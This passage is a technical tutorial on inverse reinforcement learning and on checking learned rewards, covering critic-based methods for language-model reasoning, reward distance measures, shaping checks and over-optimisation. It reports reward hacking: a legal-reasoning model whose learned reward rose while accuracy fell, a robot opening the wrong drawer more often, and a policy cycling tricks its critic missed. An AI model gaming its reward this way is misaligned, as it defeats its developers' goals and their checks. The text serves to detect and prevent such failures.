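The theory is less reassuring than the results. Li and colleagues prove that a gain of m in r̂ raises the true reward by at least m − 2He, where H is the maximum length in tokens and e is the largest error at any token. For 1,024 tokens and an error of 0.01, the subtracted term is about 20. Another theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the equivalence with fine-tuning omits.

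### A critic for reasoning steps

The log ratio can be computed from the models alone. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead trained a separate critic for their R-AIRL method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The demonstrations contain the expert's written reasoning as well as the final answer, and the critic scores the reasoning token by token.

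A critic trained only to tell expert text from model text can rely on style. To prevent this, Fanconi and colleagues included the model's own reasoning among the good examples whenever its answer matched the expert's. The bad examples were model reasoning that reached a different answer and expert reasoning they had deliberately corrupted, for instance by changing a number. The critic's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), as in AIRL. The researchers tested applying this reward at the last token only (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) and every token (dense).

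R-AIRL was tested with three models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), medical questions (MedReason) and a broad set of difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro). With the sparse reward, accuracy on GSM8K was 14 to 16 percentage points higher than with fine-tuning. On the other two datasets, the difference ranged from −3.9 to +1.7 points, with margins of error of about 2 points on each score. The paper's headline result is that R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine settings, but that count uses the best reward spacing for each setting. The sparse reward alone also beat fine-tuning in seven settings, though only the three improvements on GSM8K are clear.

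Even those are hard to interpret, because all three models had already been trained to follow instructions and the results don't include their accuracy before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have made them worse at arithmetic, in which case part of the gap comes from R-AIRL avoiding that damage.

Dense rewards were unstable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.4% on GSM8K with the dense reward, compared with 85.8% with the sparse one and 70.1% with fine-tuning. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors on individual tokens. Their training step also averages the token rewards over each response and gives every token the same credit, so the dense reward had the noise of token-level scoring without its main benefit, which is separate credit for each token.

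The critic was more useful for choosing between finished responses. When it picked the best of 16, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the model that had scored 38.4%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The critic could also locate errors. When one mistake was planted in a correct solution, the critic's sharpest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the mistake up to 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The planted mistakes were changed numbers and operators, much like the corruptions in the critic's training data, so mistakes that a model makes by itself may be harder to find.

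The method depends heavily on comparing final answers. In a test on a smaller model, adding this comparison raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. Someone who has the expert's answers can usually reward a matching answer directly, without a critic. Fanconi and colleagues report results for such an outcome reward as a reference, and it beat the best version of R-AIRL by 1 to 5 points in all nine settings.

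### Comparing each answer with the expert's

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, an adversarial method for tasks such as writing poetry, which have no final answer to match. It needs only questions and expert answers, not the expert's reasoning.

This approach starts from the same exponential solution, with a penalty weight β on the relative entropy from the reference. The gradient of the demonstrations' log-likelihood is then 1/β times the difference between the reward's average gradient on expert answers and its average gradient on the model's answers. This is the counterpart of matching feature counts. In practice, the reward comes from a critic that receives an expert answer and a model answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly,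 and the model earns 1 when the critic picks its answer by mistake.

The option of a tie matters once the model is good. If the two answers are equally good, a critic that has to choose one is right half the time, and its choices are noise. On the mathematics task, the best setting gave the critic a reward of 0.55 for a tie, slightly more than the 0.5 it can expect from guessing. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic, and the critic also trains on old answers. Without the old answers, the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

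Cai and colleagues tested the method on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (general mathematics problems) and poetry writing. The table includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another, and reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks answers. The poetry figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

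| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

RARO came close to the verifier on Countdown but stayed about 9 points behind on the two DeepMath rows. Answer matching may also have contributed to the mathematics results, since a critic that has the expert's answer can check whether the model's agrees. The poems are the better test of learning without a verifier. The improvement over fine-tuning is large there, but it depends on one judge, and the model still lost three times out of four.

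The method's main weakness also appeared in the poetry experiments, where the rewards of the model and critic oscillated during training. The quality of the poems oscillated too, though it rose overall. On Countdown, where training was stable, RARO needed more steps than training with the verifier because the critic first had to learn to judge answers. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they can't extract a stable set of criteria from it. It is therefore poorly suited to being a fixed reward that someone could inspect and reuse.

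The final critic can also run a knockout tournament between the model's own answers. With 16 answers per question, this raised the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 53.6%.

### Choosing between demonstrations, preferences and verifiers

Plain fine-tuning is still the sensible first step. It is stable, needs no sampled responses, and produces the two models that the log-ratio reward requires. Li and colleagues' method then adds one round of reinforcement learning with two frozen models, while the adversarial methods also keep training a critic. Neither adversarial paper compares its critic with the log ratio, so it isn't clear what benefit the extra computation brings. The models in all three papers had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

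These experiments provide little evidence about human preferences. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, every DPO pair used the expert's answer as the preferred response and the model's as the rejected one, so the pairs contained no information beyond the demonstrations. Human preferences can show which of two model answers is better, or that a model's answer is better than the expert's, which demonstrations alone can't show. Collecting these preferences also requires people to read and compare responses.

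Where a reliable verifier exists, the results favour using it, since it scored higher than the learned critic in every comparison in both papers. A verifier's reward usually comes only at the end of a response, and potential-based shaping with the log ratio does very little to help with this. Without discounting, the shaping adds the same total to every response to a given prompt. Both adversarial papers train with variants of GRPO, which compares the total rewards of several responses to one prompt, so in basic GRPO the shaping would cancel completely.

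When an algorithm credits each token with the rewards that follow it, as Li and colleagues' does, shaping changes that credit only by an amount that depends on the text before the token. They prove that such a change leaves the average update the same. A good potential can make the updates less noisy, but it can't lead the model to responses it never samples. Fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations before reinforcement learning can make it sample such responses, so that the verifier scores them.

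## How to check a recovered reward

A fit can run without errors and still return the wrong reward, as it did in the exit example when it omitted the ratio of baseline to sampling probabilities. Checks that need only recordings and sampled attempts are a sensible place to start because they take far less computation than training an agent.

### Testing the fit on held-out demonstrations

The fit makes the model's feature counts agree with the demonstrations, so checking the model against them proves little. The engineer can set aside ten of thirty recordings, fit the weights to the other twenty, and compare the model's feature counts with those of the ten held back. The model's counts should come from a fresh batch of sampled attempts.

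Some disagreement between the model and the recordings is normal. If the model reaches the exit 90% of the time, the success rate in ten recordings has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so eight successes would not be unusual. Five or fewer would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

If the counts match the fitted recordings but not the held-out ones, the fit has probably picked up accidents in the fitted recordings, and the engineer should use fewer features or a larger tolerance. If they match neither, the tolerance may be too large or the effective sample size too small. The engineer can also compare a feature the fit didn't use, such as route length. If the model's successful routes are twice as long as the person's, the reward probably lacks something the person cares about.

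Passing this test shows that the model predicts the person's behaviour. Many other rewards could predict it equally well.

### Refitting on resampled demonstrations

The next check is a bootstrap. The engineer draws 20 recordings at random with replacement from the original 20, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the weights. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much each weight depends on which recordings were in the set.

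In the example, the person reached the exit in 18 of 20 recordings and turned left in 11, and exact matching gave left turns a weight of 0.20. Across refits to resampled sets of recordings, that weight is negative about 25% of the time and exactly 0 another 16%, so its sign is unreliable. The engineer should drop the feature or record more demonstrations. The exit's weight is positive in practically every refit, but its size varies a lot. In about 12% of the resampled sets, every recording reaches the exit, which makes the weight infinite unless the matching allows a tolerance.

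The engineer should resample whole recordings rather than single steps, because steps within a recording depend on each other. When features always occur together, such as the exit and the tile in front of it, their weights may vary in opposite directions while their sum barely changes, which is harmless in that maze.

A stable sign doesn't prove that a preference is real, though, because nearly every refit will also reward a consistent habit.

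### Ranking trajectories of known quality

A useful reward should give good trajectories a higher return than bad ones. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) used this test on two complex manipulation tasks instead of the usual step of training an agent on the recovered reward. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

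An overall AUROC can hide a serious problem. Suppose the bad set contains 90 attempts that wander and ten that pace up and down on red tiles. If every success outscores every wanderer but every pacer outscores every success, the AUROC is still 0.90. An agent trained on this reward would learn to pace. The engineer should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of failure and deliberately produce failures that might score well.

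If the recovered reward scores pacing too high, the attempts sampled for the fit probably contained too little of it. Mixing a pacing policy into the sampling policy fixes this and keeps the action probabilities known. If the score stays high after refitting, the features may not distinguish pacing from progress.

### Why comparing rewards number by number misleads

The engineer can also test the whole procedure by choosing the reward weights, generating artificial demonstrations from them and checking whether the fit recovers those weights. Getting back 2.20 for an exit weight set to 4.39 would have exposed the missing ratio. *IR³* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, comparing the reconstructed reward with five known reward models.

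With a few independent features, the engineer can compare the weights directly. For other rewards, a direct comparison can be badly wrong. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing which policies are better. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

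Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the engineer chooses. A potential added to R changes the first term and the averages by amounts that cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

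distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

For example, an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, with γ = 0.9. R₁ gives 1 for every step that ends in B. R₂ is twice R₁ plus a shaping reward with a potential of 10 in B and 0 in A. R₃ gives 1 for every step that ends in A. The averages in the standard form weight both rooms equally.

| Step | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | C(R₁) | C(R₂) | C(R₃) |
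|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

R₁ and R₂ both make it optimal to go to B and stay there, while R₃ makes it optimal to stay in A. An entry-by-entry comparison still puts R₃ closer to R₁, with an average difference of 1, compared with 5 for R₂. EPIC correctly puts R₂ closer. Its distance from R₁ is 0, because C(R₂) is exactly twice C(R₁), while the distance between R₃ and R₁ is 1.

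EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that a trained agent's behavior wouldn't show. In a small gridworld, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. On a slippery floor, only one of them makes a detour away from a cliff worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

### Choosing the transitions to compare

The result depends on which transitions the comparison includes. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, using either random trajectories or a mixture of random and expert trajectories, then trained new agents on each reward. They designed one of the rewards, Mirage, to be misleading. It matched the true reward except near a spot that random agents rarely reach, where it was higher than at the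 real goal.

| Reward | Distance, random trajectories | Distance, mixture | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

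On random trajectories, Mirage looked better than any learned reward. Its flaw showed up on the mixture because those trajectories got past the wall and then strayed from the goal. In IRL, a policy trained alongside a reward can do well even if the reward fails to train new agents. In the AIRL rows, the policies trained alongside the rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, but new agents trained on the finished rewards failed.

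EPIC pairs states at random, so it may evaluate a learned reward on impossible transitions, where the reward's values mean little. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, reduced this problem with a distance that uses the environment's transitions. The data can still cover only a small share of the conceivable transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form so that it depends less on full coverage.

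STARC is a family of distances with a stronger guarantee. One version replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value function of a fixed policy under R, and the average is over the next state. It then divides by the size of the result and measures the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that the distance bounds the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward, both from above and from below.

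In small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But estimates from samples can be inaccurate. In a robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards were estimated to be 0.90 apart, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. The order of the rewards was still sensible, so the estimates are better for ranking candidates than for accepting or rejecting a single one.

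When nobody knows the true reward, the engineer can measure the distances between the bootstrap refits. Large distances mean the demonstrations don't determine the reward well enough. Small distances are weaker evidence that the reward is right, because every refit uses demonstrations with the same bad habits and a model with the same missing features.

These distances are designed to be unaffected by shaping, so they don't show whether a reward will make a good potential. For static IRL shaping, the engineer should also plot the potential along held-out successful trajectories and check that it rises towards the exit. Poor attempts are worth plotting too. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain in *EvIL* that a value function learned with a good policy is likely to be accurate only in states that policy visits, whereas a beginner needs guidance in other states.

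### Checks while a shaped agent trains

A shaped agent should be compared with an unshaped one, using the same training budget and several random seeds. Without this comparison, a shaping reward that lowers performance might appear to help. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), agents on a small navigation task with lava succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with a shaping reward that a language model had written.

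A behavioural clone is the other essential comparison. If the clone reaches the exit as often as the shaped agent, the engineer may not need IRL. A simple hand-written hint is also worth including. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a reward found by automated search improved learning on a new task over the task reward alone (p = 0.000005), but a reward that specified which events mattered did better. Only 4 of the 20 agents with the searched reward solved the task, compared with none of the 20 without it. A test on those counts alone gives p = 0.11, so a study with few seeds should report learning curves as well as final successes.

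The engineer should log the environment reward and the shaping reward separately. For a fixed potential that is 0 at the end, the discounted shaping rewards in every attempt must add up to exactly −Φ(s₀). If the starting potential is 2 and a program wrongly assigns a potential of 5 to an exit that the agent reaches after 50 steps, with γ = 0.99, the total is 3.03 − 2 = 1.03 instead of −2. This test also catches a wrong discount factor or a potential that changed partway through an attempt.

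If the hint is added directly to the reward, the two logs can show whether the agent is collecting the hint without finishing the task. Wang and colleagues raised a warning when the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. If both were below 0.1, they suspected that the hint was too weak. These thresholds were designed for tasks with a clear success signal, and they gave false alarms on simulated running, which has no such signal.

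A test with only helpful demonstrations can miss a broken guarantee, as it did for dynamic potential-based advice. The engineer should therefore also fit a reward to misleading demonstrations, such as recordings of someone walking to a dead end. With valid shaping, the agent should learn more slowly but eventually do as well as an unshaped agent. If it still does worse, a longer run can show whether it needs more time or the shaping has changed the task. If the misleading demonstrations help as much as the helpful ones, the improvement probably has nothing to do with what was demonstrated. For instance, any potential that lowers the agent's estimates for untried actions may reduce wasteful exploration.

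Finally, the engineer should repeat the training with the shaping reward multiplied by 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. With the same seeds, a scale of 0 must reproduce the unshaped agent exactly. If only one scale helps, the result is fragile, and the engineer should confirm it on seeds that were not used to choose the scale.

### When the recovered reward is the only objective

An agent trained only on a recovered reward may over-optimise it, so that further training raises the learned reward but worsens actual performance. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an example in a language model trained on legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%.

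Performance can also rise while a particular failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Robometer, a learned model that scores a robot's actions from camera images. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the change after training, in percentage points.

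| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer would have passed the usual checks even though it barely separated successes from wrong-drawer attempts (AUROC 0.54). Success rose, and the AUROC for separating successes from all failures was 0.85, because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. The problem also appeared on a real robot arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

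The explanation applies to any reward, including Robometer's, which doesn't come from IRL. When training penalises relative entropy from the initial policy, the best policy reweights attempts by the exponential of their reward, as in relative-entropy IRL. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score 1, all other attempts score 0, and the penalty weight is 1. Success then rises from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 25%, while the other failures become less common.

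Before training, an engineer can check the reward by running the initial policy a few hundred times, sorting the attempts by outcome and comparing the average reward of each kind of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. If a failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues tested this prediction in nine studies, and it held in all of them. However, the check can only find failures that the initial policy already produces, and an agent that starts from random actions may discover pacing much later.

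Luo and colleagues fixed this by rescoring each attempt on images with the irrelevant objects put back in their original places. The equivalent in the maze is to remove or correct the feature that makes the failure look like progress.

The engineer should also freeze the reward and train several new agents from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue for this because a reward that worked for the policy trained alongside it can fail to train another. They studied rewards learned from preferences, but Sapora and colleagues found the same problem with modern deep IRL, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Averaging several reward networks, together with random policy resets and a more stable training objective, improved the results.

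At least one run should continue well past the planned training time. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents trained on repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in three simulated tasks. But in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair.

Changing the environment can expose errors that retraining misses. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained agents on a true reward and on a learned one that worked quite differently. The agents had almost identical returns in two gridworlds, but in a third, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

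*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes another test for adversarial rewards, which is to pause the policy and keep training the classifier. If the rewards for the same behaviour still vary widely, the agent has no stable target to learn from.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Counts match the fitted recordings but not the held-out ones | Too many features or too small a tolerance | Merge or drop features, or raise the tolerance |
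| A weight changes sign between refits | Too few demonstrations, or features that occur together | Record more, or merge the features |
| One kind of failure outranks successes | The fit's samples lacked it, or no feature identifies it | Sample that failure, or add a feature |
| Shaping rewards don't add up to −Φ(s₀) | Nonzero final potential, or a potential that changed during an attempt | Set the final potential to 0 and update only between attempts |
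| Shaped agent learns no faster | Flat potential or too small a scale | Use a learned state value, or raise the scale |
| Shaped agent ends up worse than the unshaped one | Invalid shaping, or too little time to unlearn a bad hint | Check the shaping formula, lower the scale or train longer |
| Recovered reward rises while task success falls | Over-optimisation | Stop earlier, then refit with the new failures among the samples |
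| New agents fail on a reward that worked before | The reward is accurate only near the original policy's behaviour | Sample more widely and average several refits |
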